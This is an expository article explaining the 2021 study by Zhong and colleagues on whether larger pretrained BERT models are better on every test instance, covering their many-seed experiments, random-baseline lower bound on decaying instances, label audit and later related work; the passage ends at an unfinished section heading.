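# Are larger language models better on every example? The 2021 finding of Zhong, Ghosh, Klein and Steinhardt

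## Why comparing one large model with one small model misleads

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and its size usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models have tended to score higher on tests of language understanding, but a test score is an average. If a small model gets 74% of a test right and a large one gets 84%, the large model may have got everything right that the small one did, plus another 10% of the test. It may also have gained 15% and lost 5%. The scores are the same in both cases, but the lost answers matter to anyone who replaces a working model with a larger one and cares about particular inputs.

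*Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, August 2021) examines whether larger models do at least as well as smaller ones on every instance, or individual test example. Ruiqi Zhong, Dhruba Ghosh, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that their larger models were not uniformly better in this sense, but they had to train dozens of models of each size to support that answer.

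### BERT and the three tasks

The study used BERT, a text model that Google researchers released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe its two training stages in *BERT*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict 15% of the word pieces in passages from books and Wikipedia, with most of those pieces blanked out. It also learns to judge whether one sentence really followed another in the source. Neither exercise needs human labels. In finetuning, the developer adds one small output layer and keeps training the whole model on labelled examples of a single task. Finetuning takes much less computing than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour per task on one Cloud TPU, Google's rented AI hardware.

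Pretraining starts from random weights, and finetuning adds a new output layer with random weights and shuffles the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a different seed gives a somewhat different model. Devlin and colleagues had already found that finetuning their larger model on small datasets sometimes went badly, so they ran it several times and kept the best run.

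Zhong and colleagues finetuned their models on three English classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark by Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018).

- **MNLI** (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) gives the model two sentences. The model decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or neither. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, print the pair "Met my first girlfriend that way" and "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", with the label contradiction.
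- **QQP** (Quora Question Pairs) gives two questions from the website Quora and asks whether they mean the same. "How is public breastfeeding seen where you live?" and "How is breastfeeding in public seen in your country?" count as a match.
- **SST-2** (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) gives a sentence or fragment from a film review, such as "softheaded metaphysical claptrap", and asks whether it is positive or negative. That one is negative.

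MNLI is the hardest of the three tasks for these models, and Zhong and colleagues analyse it most closely. The figures below are for MNLI unless otherwise noted.

### What the evidence suggested in 2020

Nobody had measured how many instances get worse with size. Researchers had indirect evidence, and it pointed both ways.

Zhong and colleagues cite two papers in support of the optimistic view, both on how models cope with text unlike their training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one source of text and tested them on another, such as film critics' one-line verdicts followed by long reviews by ordinary viewers. Older networks without pretraining sometimes did much worse on the new source. On a sentence-similarity test, one lost over 35%, while RoBERTa, a BERT variant with more pretraining data,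 slightly improved. If larger pretrained models hold up better on every kind of text, they may also be better on every individual example.

The evidence is too weak to support this argument. The striking contrast in that work is between models with and without pretraining. When Hendrycks and colleagues compared sizes, they found that larger BERT models did not narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text, and they caution in their abstract that "larger models are not necessarily more robust". The larger BERT often scored higher than the smaller on unfamiliar text, but not always. After training on news headlines, the larger model had a correlation of 63.6 with human similarity ratings on another news source, where 100 is perfect, against 69.9 for the smaller model.

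The second paper, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), has a similar limit. It compared BERT and RoBERTa, at 110 million parameters each, with two older networks that had 4 million parameters or fewer and no pretraining. After training on a related dataset, BERT reached 73.5% accuracy on MNLI, and the better of the older networks reached 60.9%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size because the models differed in both size and pretraining.

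Better support for uniform improvement came from image models. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured how badly models of many sizes predicted each of a thousand random test images, pixel by pixel. In "essentially all cases" this error, called the loss, fell smoothly as the models grew, just as the average did. They expected the same for other kinds of data, and found it in a quick look at some text passages. The curves for individual images measure pixel prediction, although Zhong and colleagues describe the result as being about classification loss. A model can get steadily better at predicting raw data and still start getting a particular classification question wrong.

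The opposing evidence came from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained image classifiers of increasing width to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men are rare in that dataset, so gender is a tempting shortcut, and the training procedure gave extra weight to rare groups to discourage it. Average error still improved with width. Error on the worst group went the other way, from 25.6% in the narrowest network to over 60% in the widest ones. Their explanation is that a small network can't memorise the rare cases and has to learn what blond hair looks like, while a large one can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the exceptions, which does nothing for new blond men. (Without the extra weighting, the worst group did badly at every size.)

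But unlike BERT, these classifiers had no pretraining, so in 2020 it was unclear whether the harm would carry over to BERT.

### The naive comparison

The obvious experiment is to finetune one large model and one smaller one, then list the instances that only the smaller one gets right. Zhong and colleagues did this with the two largest sizes in their study, BASE and LARGE. At face value, LARGE was worse on 4.5% of instances and better on 7%, a net gain of 2.5 points.

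They then compared two BASE models that differed only in their finetuning seed. The models' overall accuracies were 0.1 points apart, yet they disagreed on about 8% of instances. Each was therefore "worse" than the other on roughly 4% of the test, though neither had lost an ability that the other had. The 4.5% of apparent losses for LARGE is close to what changing the seed alone produces, so the list of bad instances from the naive experiment may be mostly noise.

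Disagreement between runs is easy to miss because overall accuracy is so steady. On a test of 10,000 instances, a disagreement of 8% means that 800 answers flip between right and wrong from one run to the next. If 405 flip one way and 395 the other, the score changes by ten answers, or 0.1 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that overall accuracy across runs of a given size had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.3 points. The rate of disagreement between two runs was around 40 times as large.

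Zhong et al. attribute the flipping of individual answers between training runs to underspecification, meaning that many solutions fit the training data about equally well and the random seed determines which one a run reaches. A bigger test set makes the average accuracy steadier, but the answer to any one instance stays as noisy as before. Only more training runs can show whether a model size tends to get that instance right.

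### Fifty runs for each size

Zhong and colleagues therefore compared model sizes by instance accuracy, which is how often models of a given size get an instance right over all the seeds that could have been used for pretraining and finetuning. An instance is decaying if its true instance accuracy is lower for the larger size than for the smaller. A single run gives only a 0 or a 1 for each instance, so estimating instance accuracy takes many runs.

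Zhong and colleagues pretrained all their models themselves, in five sizes, because downloading Google's models would have given them many finetuning seeds but only one pretraining seed per size. The three smallest follow designs from *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019), which had released a set of miniature BERT models. The table gives the parameter counts of the original models with the same layout.

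| Size | Layers | Width of each layer | Parameters | MNLI accuracy, retrained | MNLI accuracy, original release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 4 | 256 | 11 million | 74.3% | 74.6% |
| SMALL | 4 | 512 | 29 million | 76.7% | 77.3% |
| MEDIUM | 8 | 512 | 42 million | 78.9% | 79.6% |
| BASE | 12 | 768 | 110 million | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| LARGE | 24 | 1,024 | 340 million | 83.8% | 86.8% |

At each of five model sizes, Zhong et al. pretrained ten models with different seeds and finetuned each one five times on each task, which gave 50 finetuned models per size and task. Pretraining took about 3,840 hours on eight-core TPUs, and finetuning took about 1,200 more. They chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each size and task, so that no size had to use settings suited to another. They also moved 50,000 of MNLI's roughly 400,000 training pairs into the test data, because the standard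 in-domain development set has only 10,000.

To save money, Zhong et al. pretrained on passages of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 512, since the computation this kind of model needs grows with the square of the passage length. They doubled the number of training steps to compensate. On QQP and SST-2, the retrained models came within a point of Google's originals. On MNLI, BASE and LARGE fell 2 to 3 points short, so the retrained LARGE matched Google's BASE. The larger models were still better on average in every task. But the LARGE in this study is weaker than the one most people used, and Google's version may get some instances right that this one gets wrong.

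### Where the noise comes from

With runs that vary both seeds, one can ask how much of the error on an instance comes from the model size as such and how much from luck. Suppose that models of one size get an instance right with probability *a*. Their error rate on it is 1 − *a*, and a line of algebra splits this in two:

1 − *a* = (1 − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term is the squared bias, which measures how wrong the models are on average over seeds. The second is the variance, the part of the error that comes from differences between training runs. For an instance with *a* = 0.8, the error rate of 0.20 consists of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance.

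The variance splits further into a part from pretraining and a part from finetuning. An instance that half of all runs get right has a variance of 0.25. If half of the pretrained models always get it right after finetuning and the other half never do, all of that variance comes from pretraining. If every pretrained model gets it right in half of its finetuning runs, all of it comes from finetuning. Formally, pretraining variance is the variance, across pretraining seeds, of the average result over finetuning seeds. Finetuning variance is the variance across finetuning seeds for one pretrained model, averaged over pretrained models.

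Pretraining variance is easy to overestimate because, with only five finetuning runs per pretrained model, the averages differ even if the pretrained models are all equally good. In the second imaginary case, these differences alone would look like a pretraining variance of 0.05, several times the real average. Zhong and colleagues estimate this excess and subtract it.

Averaged over all MNLI test instances, the results for the smallest and largest sizes are:

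| Size | Squared bias | Pretraining variance | Finetuning variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINI | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.036 |
| LARGE | 0.111 | 0.007 | 0.043 |

Each row adds up to the error rate for that model size, about 26% for MINI and 16% for LARGE. The disagreement rates follow from the same numbers. Two finetuning runs from one pretrained model disagree at a rate of twice the finetuning variance, about 7% for MINI and 8.6% for LARGE, which matches what Zhong and colleagues counted directly. When the pretraining seeds also differ, the rate is 10 to 11% at every size.

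Finetuning variance is 2 to 8 times pretraining variance across the three tasks. It grows with model size, although more accurate models would be expected to vary less, since a model that is always right has no variance. When Zhong and colleagues compared sizes at equal levels of bias, the larger models still usually had more finetuning variance, with an exception among the small sizes on SST-2. Pretraining variance was lower for LARGE than for BASE on every task, but the order of the other sizes varied.

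Finetuning runs alone cannot make up for having few pretraining seeds, even though pretraining adds less variance than finetuning. A mean over ten pretrained models with five finetuning runs each has an error variance of one tenth of the pretraining variance plus one fiftieth of the finetuning variance. For MINI that is 0.0017 plus 0.0007, so pretraining accounts for most of the remaining error, and only pretraining more models can reduce that part. Even with 50 runs per size, each instance accuracy is an estimate, and among tens of thousands of instances some will seem to decay by chance. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared their results with a random baseline, which shows how many apparent losses noise alone produces.

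## How to separate real losses from training noise

Zhong and colleagues' test estimates how many instances larger models truly do worse on, without identifying which ones. It counts the instances on which the larger models did clearly worse, then subtracts the number that noise alone would produce.

1. Train an even number of models of each size, changing only the seed from run to run.
2. For each instance, find the share of runs of each size that got it right. This is the estimated instance accuracy.
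3. Subtract the smaller size's instance accuracy from the larger size's. A negative difference is an apparent loss.
4. Build the random baseline. Put half of the small models and half of the large ones in group A and the rest in group B, then subtract group B's accuracy from group A's on each instance.
5. Choose a negative threshold *t*. Take the share of instances whose real difference is at or below *t*, and subtract the share whose baseline difference is at or below *t*.
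6. Repeat step 5 for other thresholds. The largest gap is a lower bound on the decaying fraction.

Groups A and B contain the same mixture of sizes, so any difference between them is due to chance. If the runs are independent, this baseline difference has the same variance on every instance as the difference in the real comparison, but its mean is zero. Comparing small models with other small models would be simpler, but each group would have half as many runs as in the real comparison, and the result would reflect the noise of only one size.

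Zhong and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a single instance, four pretrained models of each size, and three finetuning runs per model:

| Pretrained model | MINI runs that are right | LARGE runs that are right | Baseline group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | B |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |

MINI is right in 5 of 12 runs (0.42) and LARGE in 9 of 12 (0.75), so the real difference is +0.33. Groups A and B are each right in 7 of 12 runs (0.58), so the baseline difference is 0. LARGE seems to have improved on this instance, so the instance counts towards neither share at any negative threshold.

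The full comparison of MINI with LARGE on MNLI used ten results per size for each instance. A threshold of −0.4 selects the instances that LARGE got right at least four fewer times than MINI.

| Threshold *t* | Real differences at or below *t* | Baseline differences at or below *t* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| −0.9 | 0.91% | 0.000014% | 0.91% |
| −1.0 | 0.48% | 0.000002% | 0.48% |

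The stricter thresholds let in almost no noise, but they also leave out most of the losses. The largest gap is about 4%, so LARGE is worse than MINI on at least about 4% of instances. (The tiny baseline shares can't come from a single split, since one instance in a test of 10,000 is already 0.01%. They must average over many of the 63,504 ways to choose group A.)

### Why the gap is a lower bound

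Zhong and colleagues prove that, for any threshold fixed in advance,

decaying fraction ≥ E[*D*(*t*) − *B*(*t*)]

Here *D*(*t*) is the share of real differences at or below *t*, *B*(*t*) is the same share for the baseline, and E is the average over all the seeds the experiment could have used. Every term is an average over instances, so the inequality holds if it holds for each instance. An instance adds 1 to the left side if it is decaying and 0 otherwise. It adds to the right side the probability that its real difference is at or below *t*, minus the probability that its baseline difference is.

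For a decaying instance the inequality always holds, because the left side is 1 and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

For any other instance the left side is 0, so the real difference must fall to *t* or below no more often than the baseline difference does. Suppose there are *n* runs of each size. Let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the numbers of right answers in the two halves of the small runs, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ the same for the large runs. Then:

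real difference = (*L*₁ + *L*₂ − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *n*

baseline difference = (*L*₁ + *S*₁ − *L*₂ − *S*₂) / *n*

The real difference and the baseline difference both contain *L*₁ − *S*₂. The real difference then adds *L*₂ and subtracts *S*₁, while the baseline does the opposite. Because the instance isn't decaying, each large run is at least as likely to be right as each small run. *L*₂ is therefore at least as likely as *S*₁ to reach any given count, which is called stochastic dominance. The real difference stochastically dominates the baseline difference because it adds the count that tends to be higher and subtracts the one that tends to be lower. It is therefore no more likely than the baseline difference to be *t* or below. The last line of the printed proof states this dominance backwards, but the theorem is correct.

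The proof also shows why the true decaying fraction may be well above the bound. The two probabilities cancel on instances where the two sizes are equally good, but the baseline subtracts too much on instances where the larger size is better. The test also misses most instances on which the larger size is only slightly worse, because their differences rarely reach the threshold.

The same argument limits the errors in a list of suspected decaying instances, meaning those at or below *t*. On average, the non-decaying instances on the list make up no more than *B*(*t*) of the test set. At a threshold of −0.4, they are at most about one in twelve of the instances on the list, and at −0.9 there are almost none.

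### Runs that share a pretrained model

The proof assumes all runs are independent, but the 50 runs of each size came from only ten pretrained models. The five finetuning runs from each model share its strengths and weaknesses.

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which this breaks the theorem. Suppose one small pretrained model in ten gets an instance right after every finetuning run and the other nine never do, so the small size has an instance accuracy of 0.1. Every large pretrained model gets the instance right in 20% of its finetuning runs, so the large size has an accuracy of 0.2 and the instance isn't decaying. Now take two pretrained models of each size, with unlimited finetuning runs, and set *t* at −0.8. With probability 0.01, both small models always get the instance right, and the real difference is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Each baseline group contains one small and one large model,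 so its accuracy is either 0.1 or 0.6, and the baseline difference can't go below −0.5. If every instance in a test were like this one, the expected gap would be 1% even though no instance was decaying.

They think such cases are unlikely to matter much in practice, because pretraining variance is small and using ten pretrained models limits the effect of outliers. To make the bound rigorous, though, they combined the five finetuning runs of each pretrained model into one ensemble prediction, leaving ten independent results per size, each either right or wrong. This lowered the MINI–LARGE bound from 6%, calculated as if all 50 runs were independent, to the 4% given above.

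This fix changes what the test measures, because an instance can decay for ensembles without decaying for single models. In the example above, suppose each ensemble takes a majority vote of five runs. The small size stays at 0.1 because its runs always agree, but the large size drops from 0.2 to about 0.06, so it now does worse on an instance where its single runs did better. The 4% is therefore a bound for ensembles of five. For single models, which most people would use, the estimate is 6%, but it is less reliable.

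### Choosing the threshold, and the missing error bar

The theorem holds for a threshold chosen before seeing the data. Zhong and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the largest gap in their own data, which favours thresholds where noise happened to widen the gap.

Zhong et al. estimated this bias by treating their ten pretrained models of each size as the whole population. They drew ten of each with replacement, found the best threshold, and applied it to a fresh draw. The bias is how much lower the bound is with that threshold than with the fresh draw's own best threshold. They write that the bias is at most about 10% of the bound, but 13 of their 30 estimates for decaying instances are higher. The highest is 14.9%, for BASE against LARGE on MNLI. For MINI against LARGE it is 9.7%, which would reduce a bound of 4.0% to about 3.6%. This correction is too small to undermine the finding,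 and anyone repeating the test can avoid the bias by fixing *t* in advance.

A more serious gap is that the theorem holds only on average over repeated experiments. A single experiment can give a figure above the true decaying fraction, and Zhong and colleagues give no confidence interval to show how far above it might be. A large test set doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every instance is evaluated with the same few models. If one LARGE model happened to train poorly, it would lower the estimated accuracy on many instances at once.

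*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which deals with a similar problem for ordinary scores. The method repeatedly resamples both the pretraining seeds and the test examples, and uses the spread of the resulting scores as the uncertainty. Both kinds of resampling matter. When Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, the p-value (a measure of how easily chance could explain a difference) was 0.005 with only the seeds resampled and 0.053 with only the examples resampled. With both resampled it was 0.132, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for ruling out chance.

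Their proof covers scores that average over models, such as accuracy, but the decaying fraction depends on the combined results of all the models on each instance. A resample can also contain the same model twice, which violates the independence that the random baseline requires. A confidence interval for the bound would therefore require a separate proof.

### Comparison with a standard test

Zhong and colleagues first tried an established method that combines Fisher's exact test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each instance, Fisher's test calculates a p-value, which is the probability that chance would favour the small models at least as strongly as observed if size made no difference. With thousands of instances, some p-values will be low by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by finding the largest share *s* of instances whose p-values are all below *s*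 × *q*, where *q* is the proportion of false discoveries the researcher will accept. The lower bound on the share of real losses is then *s* × (1 − *q*).

This method fails with two models per size. The strongest evidence of decay is that both small models are right and both large ones are wrong. There are six equally likely ways to place two right answers among four models, so the p-value can't go below 1/6, or about 17%. More than a sixth of the test examples would have to show this pattern before the procedure counted any of them as decay.

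Even with ten models per size, the procedure misses many losses. If the small size is right seven times out of ten and the large size three times, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The procedure could count that instance as a loss only if the instances it counted made up at least about 9% of the test set. The newer test can use such instances because its random baseline measures how often noise produces a difference of −0.4 across the actual test set. Noise rarely does so, because every run gives the same answer on most instances. Fisher's test is applied to each instance separately, so it doesn't take this into account.

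The table shows the lower bounds from both methods on MNLI, using ensembles. Zhong and colleagues gave the older method an advantage by choosing the *q* that produced its highest bound.

| Pretrained models per size | MINI–LARGE, random baseline | MINI–LARGE, Fisher and Benjamini–Hochberg | BASE–LARGE, random baseline | BASE–LARGE, Fisher and Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
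| 4 | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 8 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |

### How many seeds are enough

With two pretrained models per size, the bound was above zero for every pair of sizes on MNLI. Zhong and colleagues concluded that they could have used two pretraining seeds instead of ten to show that decaying instances exist, which would have used 80% less pretraining compute. The method needs at least two models per size because the baseline splits them in half.

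With only two seeds, the MINI–LARGE bound is 1.9%, less than half of what ten seeds give. The bound was still rising between eight and ten seeds, so more would probably have raised it further. An unusual training run can also distort a two-seed result, and without a confidence interval the researcher would have no warning of one. Two seeds are enough for a first check on whether anything decays, but too few for a good estimate of how much.

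### Running the test today

Readers can try the test without training any models, because Zhong and colleagues released their models, predictions and code, including the ensembled results. For QQP, the files record whether each of the 50 models of each size was right on each of 79,497 question pairs.

For a new comparison, a researcher needs several seeds at each of two or more sizes, with everything else held constant. The MultiBERTs are 25 BERT models with different pretraining seeds, but all are BASE-sized. Comparing them with the LARGE models from Zhong and colleagues would mix the effects of size and pretraining recipe. They are still useful for measuring noise. On MNLI, two MultiBERTs models gave the same answer on 93.6% of examples when they shared a pretraining seed and on 90.1% when they didn't. On a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut, they agreed on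 88.3% and 81.9%. The pretraining seed matters more on such unusual text, so testing on it requires more pretrained models.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a better fit. It provides models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These newer-style models predict the next token and can answer multiple-choice questions without finetuning, so each pretrained model gives one result per question and there are no finetuning runs to combine. Some of the benchmarks are unsuitable because models of every size score no better than guessing on them. All sizes beat chance on others, including ARC (Easy) and SciQ, two sets of science questions.

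van der Wal and colleagues also found two outliers among the ten largest models, both with sudden jumps in training loss. Two bad runs out of ten can lower an estimated instance accuracy by at most 0.2, which isn't enough on its own to reach a threshold of −0.4. But someone who picked two of the ten at random would have a 38% chance of including at least one outlier, and it would then supply half of the evidence for that size.

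Larger collections of models exist, but with fewer repeated training runs. *DataDecide* (2025) covers models of 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 text datasets, and uses three seeds for its small-model experiments. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports results for 375 models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it measures noise between successive steps of training. Snapshots from one training run can't replace separate seeds, because they share the same starting weights and most of the same training history. Finetuning runs that share a pretrained model have a similar problem.

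Few groups can afford to pretrain a very large model even twice, but they can still test the narrower question of whether one particular model does worse than another on a given example. Many current language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this prediction noise and finds that it is usually larger than the noise from having a limited set of questions. Repeated answers from each model could replace seeds in the test. Instance accuracy would then be the share of correct attempts, and the random baseline would mix attempts from both models.

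Repeated answers satisfy the independence assumption. Wang points out that their errors are also independent from one question to the next, whereas a training seed affects many questions together. With thousands of questions, the gap at a fixed threshold should be close to its average, so the missing confidence interval matters less. This version suits a company deciding whether to replace one model with another, but it can't show that size caused the losses, because two particular models can differ reliably even when they are the same size. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, one benchmark showed more statistically significant differences than chance would explain.

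## What the test found, and whether the larger models were truly wrong

Zhong and colleagues found decaying instances on all three tasks and between every pair of model sizes. They also ran the test in the opposite direction, which gives a lower bound on the share of instances that improve with size.

| Task | Sizes | Overall accuracy | Larger size worse on at least | Larger size better on at least |
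|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MINI to LARGE | 74.3% to 83.8% | 5.9% | 21.4% |
| MNLI | BASE to LARGE | 81.2% to 83.8% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| QQP | MINI to LARGE | 87.3% to 91.0% | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| QQP | BASE to LARGE | 90.6% to 91.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| SST-2 | MINI to LARGE | 92.8% to 94.8% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| SST-2 | BASE to LARGE | 94.6% to 94.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The share of instances that improved minus the share that got worse doesn't equal the change in accuracy. If MINI gets an instance right in 50% of runs and LARGE in 90%, that counts as one improved instance but adds only 0.4 of a right answer to the average score. Accuracy can therefore rise only slightly even when results change on many instances. From BASE to LARGE, accuracy on QQP rose by 0.4 points, but LARGE did worse on at least 1.6% of the question pairs and better on at least 3.2%.

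These bounds treat all 50 runs of each size as independent. The abstract gives a lower range, 1–4%, which is consistent with the stricter ensemble version of the test, where the MNLI bound is 4.0%. Zhong and colleagues report the stricter figure only for MNLI, but if the other bounds fell by the same proportion, they would be about 2.4% for QQP and 1.4% for SST-2.

Wider size gaps usually bring both more losses and more gains. On MNLI, LARGE is worse than BASE on at least 2.1% of instances, MEDIUM on at least 4.0%, SMALL on at least 5.2% and MINI on at least 5.9%. The gains rise in the same order, from 10.1% to 21.4%. One slight exception is that going from MINI to BASE brings more losses (6.0%) than going from MINI to LARGE (5.9%). Part of the rise in losses and gains may come from the test, which misses most small differences. If the larger model does worse on the same instances but by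 a greater margin when the size gap is wider, the test will detect more of these losses even if their true number stays the same.

### Were the labels wrong?

An instance counts as a loss when the model's answer stops matching the label, but some labels are wrong. In one MNLI example, the premise describes an interest rate as the price charged per unit of money borrowed, and the second sentence reads "Interest rate is defined as the total amount of money borrowed". The dataset wrongly labels the pair as entailment. MINI nearly always predicts entailment, perhaps because the sentences share so many words, while LARGE rarely does. If every decaying instance were like this one, the larger models might be better on every instance.

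To find out, Ruiqi Zhong, the first author, checked the labels of 100 instances per task. Each instance was equally likely to come from the decaying group or from the rest of the test set, which served as a control. He didn't know which group each one came from. The decaying group contained only extreme cases, with a difference of −0.9 or below between LARGE and MINI. He marked a debatable label as "fine" if he could see a reason for it.

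| Task | Group | Correct | Fine | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Decaying | 66% | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| MNLI | Control | 86% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| QQP | Decaying | 60% | 26% | 10% | 2% |
| QQP | Control | 87% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| SST-2 | Decaying | 55% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| SST-2 | Control | 88% | 4% | 0% | 6% |

The objection is partly right, because doubtful labels are more common among the decaying instances on every task. But more than half of the decaying instances have correct labels. Many of the unsure cases in SST-2 are fragments that mean little out of context, such as "crime drama" and "fathom", both labelled negative.

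The extreme group makes up 0.91% of the MNLI test set, and noise accounts for almost none of it. If 66% of its labels are correct, LARGE is truly wrong on about 0.6% of all instances. Counting the debatable labels would raise this to about 0.75%. Zhong and colleagues don't report the size of the extreme group for QQP or SST-2, though anyone could calculate it from the predictions they released.

Nobody checked the labels of the milder cases, where the difference lies between −0.4 and −0.9, and their rate of labelling errors could be quite different. We therefore can't take 66% of the full 4% and conclude that LARGE is truly wrong on 2.6% of instances. Mislabelled instances may be concentrated at the extreme, because a good model will reject a plainly wrong label in almost every run, and the milder cases would then have better labels. But the milder cases may also include more ambiguous examples,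 on which runs disagree.

### How far to trust the label check

The samples are small. The 100 instances per task include the controls, so the figures for decaying instances come from about 50 examples for MNLI, 46 for QQP and 56 for SST-2. With 50 examples, a result of 66% is compatible with a true share from about 52% to 78%. Sampling error alone therefore means the true figure could be 0.5% or 0.7% rather than the estimated 0.6%.

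Some of the judgements are also open to dispute. Zhong marked the labels of all three of these decaying instances as correct:

- **QQP:** "Will there be a civil war if Trump doesn't become president?" and "Will there be a second civil war if Trump becomes president?" The label says that these questions mean the same.
- **MNLI:** The premise says that an exhibit presents total national emissions, and the second sentence says that it contains total regional emissions. The label is entailment.
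- **SST-2:** "of spontaneity in its execution and a dearth of real poignancy". The label is positive.

Many readers would reject all three labels and agree with LARGE's predictions. Zhong's standard also seems to vary. He rejected a label that equated a question about a dog whining after being spayed with one about a dog whining in general, but accepted one that equated a sore on the bottom of the tongue with a sore on the tip.

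A lenient judge would accept too many labels in both groups, so leniency can't easily explain the difference between them. But it does affect the 0.6% estimate, which depends on the absolute share of correct labels. If a stricter reader rejected five more of the MNLI labels, the share would fall to about 56% and the estimate to 0.5%.

The second author, Dhruba Ghosh, repeated the procedure and reached the same qualitative result, so the finding that many decaying instances have correct labels is less likely to reflect one person's reading. The paper does not report his percentages or how often the two agreed, so his check does not make the figure of 66% more precise.

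A single sound case would be enough to show that larger models are not uniformly better, so the claim doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Several cases on the list are hard to dispute. One MNLI pair, labeled entailment, is "Impossible." and "Cannot be done." Another, labeled contradiction, is "He sat up, trying to free himself." and "He was trying to take a nap." MINI almost always gets both right, while LARGE almost always gets both wrong.

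### The search for a pattern

Those two pairs look easy, and nothing obvious explains why a larger model would fail on them. Zhong and colleagues read through the correctly labelled decaying instances and found no pattern they could interpret. They suggested adding more information to each test example, such as whether it requires reasoning about numbers or handling negation, or how much people disagree about the answer. Researchers could then check whether the decaying instances cluster in any category.

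Zhong later developed tools that could automate this search. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a few samples from two groups of texts and asked it to propose differences. A second model then checked how often each description held on a larger sample. On 54 classification datasets, the best version produced a description close to a human one 76% of the time. They used the method to find shortcuts in datasets, among other things, but didn't apply it to decaying instances.

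In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closer to the question with a later version of the system, which they used to compare inputs that only one of two models got right. They finetuned one model on MNLI and another on SNLI, a similar dataset based on image captions, and tested both on MNLI. An informal tone was about 8 points more common in one group of inputs than in the other. The paper is inconsistent about which model this favours. Its reported result favours the SNLI model, but its suggested explanation, that MNLI contains more informal text, favours the MNLI model. A second comparison was between two larger language models judging whether a statement undermines a claim. The system linked one model's errors to positive or uplifting language, possibly because that model confused undermining a claim with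 expressing a negative feeling.

*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots that users rated about equally overall. Users preferred Llama-3-70B on open-ended questions and Claude-3-Opus on questions that were technical or contained code. The operators of the rating site had reached a similar conclusion by hand.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size, because the models differed in their training data or came from different developers. The three papers therefore do not explain the pattern behind the decaying instances. Researchers could apply the newer tools to those instances without any new training, because the predictions of MINI and LARGE are already public.

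### Momentum from one size to the next

Zhong and colleagues did find some regularity in how accuracy on individual instances changes with model size. They asked whether an instance that improves from MINI to MEDIUM is also more likely to improve from MEDIUM to LARGE, and called this tendency momentum.

On MNLI, the plain correlation between the two changes is zero, but this is misleading because accuracy can't go above 100% or below 0%. If MINI never gets an instance right and MEDIUM always does, LARGE can't improve, and in the opposite case LARGE can't do any worse. A large change in one direction is then followed by either no change or a change in the other direction, which lowers the correlation and can cancel out a real tendency to keep improving.

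To remove this effect, Zhong and colleagues sorted the instances into ten groups by MEDIUM's accuracy, each covering ten percentage points. Instances within a group have about the same room to improve or get worse. On MNLI, the correlation was positive in all ten groups, ranging from 0.03 to 0.33. For the closer sizes SMALL, MEDIUM and BASE, it was higher in every group, ranging from 0.07 to 0.40.

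Among instances where MEDIUM is equally accurate, a large gain from MINI to MEDIUM means that MINI did badly. Momentum therefore means that LARGE tends to do better on the instances where MINI did worse. It also means that LARGE tends to do worse on instances where MEDIUM lost ground to MINI than on others with the same MEDIUM accuracy, so some losses may be part of a longer decline.

But this is a weak guide to any one instance. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The MNLI correlations are also lowest, at 0.03 and 0.09, in the two end groups, which hold most of the instances. On QQP, the correlations for MINI, MEDIUM and LARGE are smaller still, between −0.01 and 0.16.

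### Which models and comparisons the result covers

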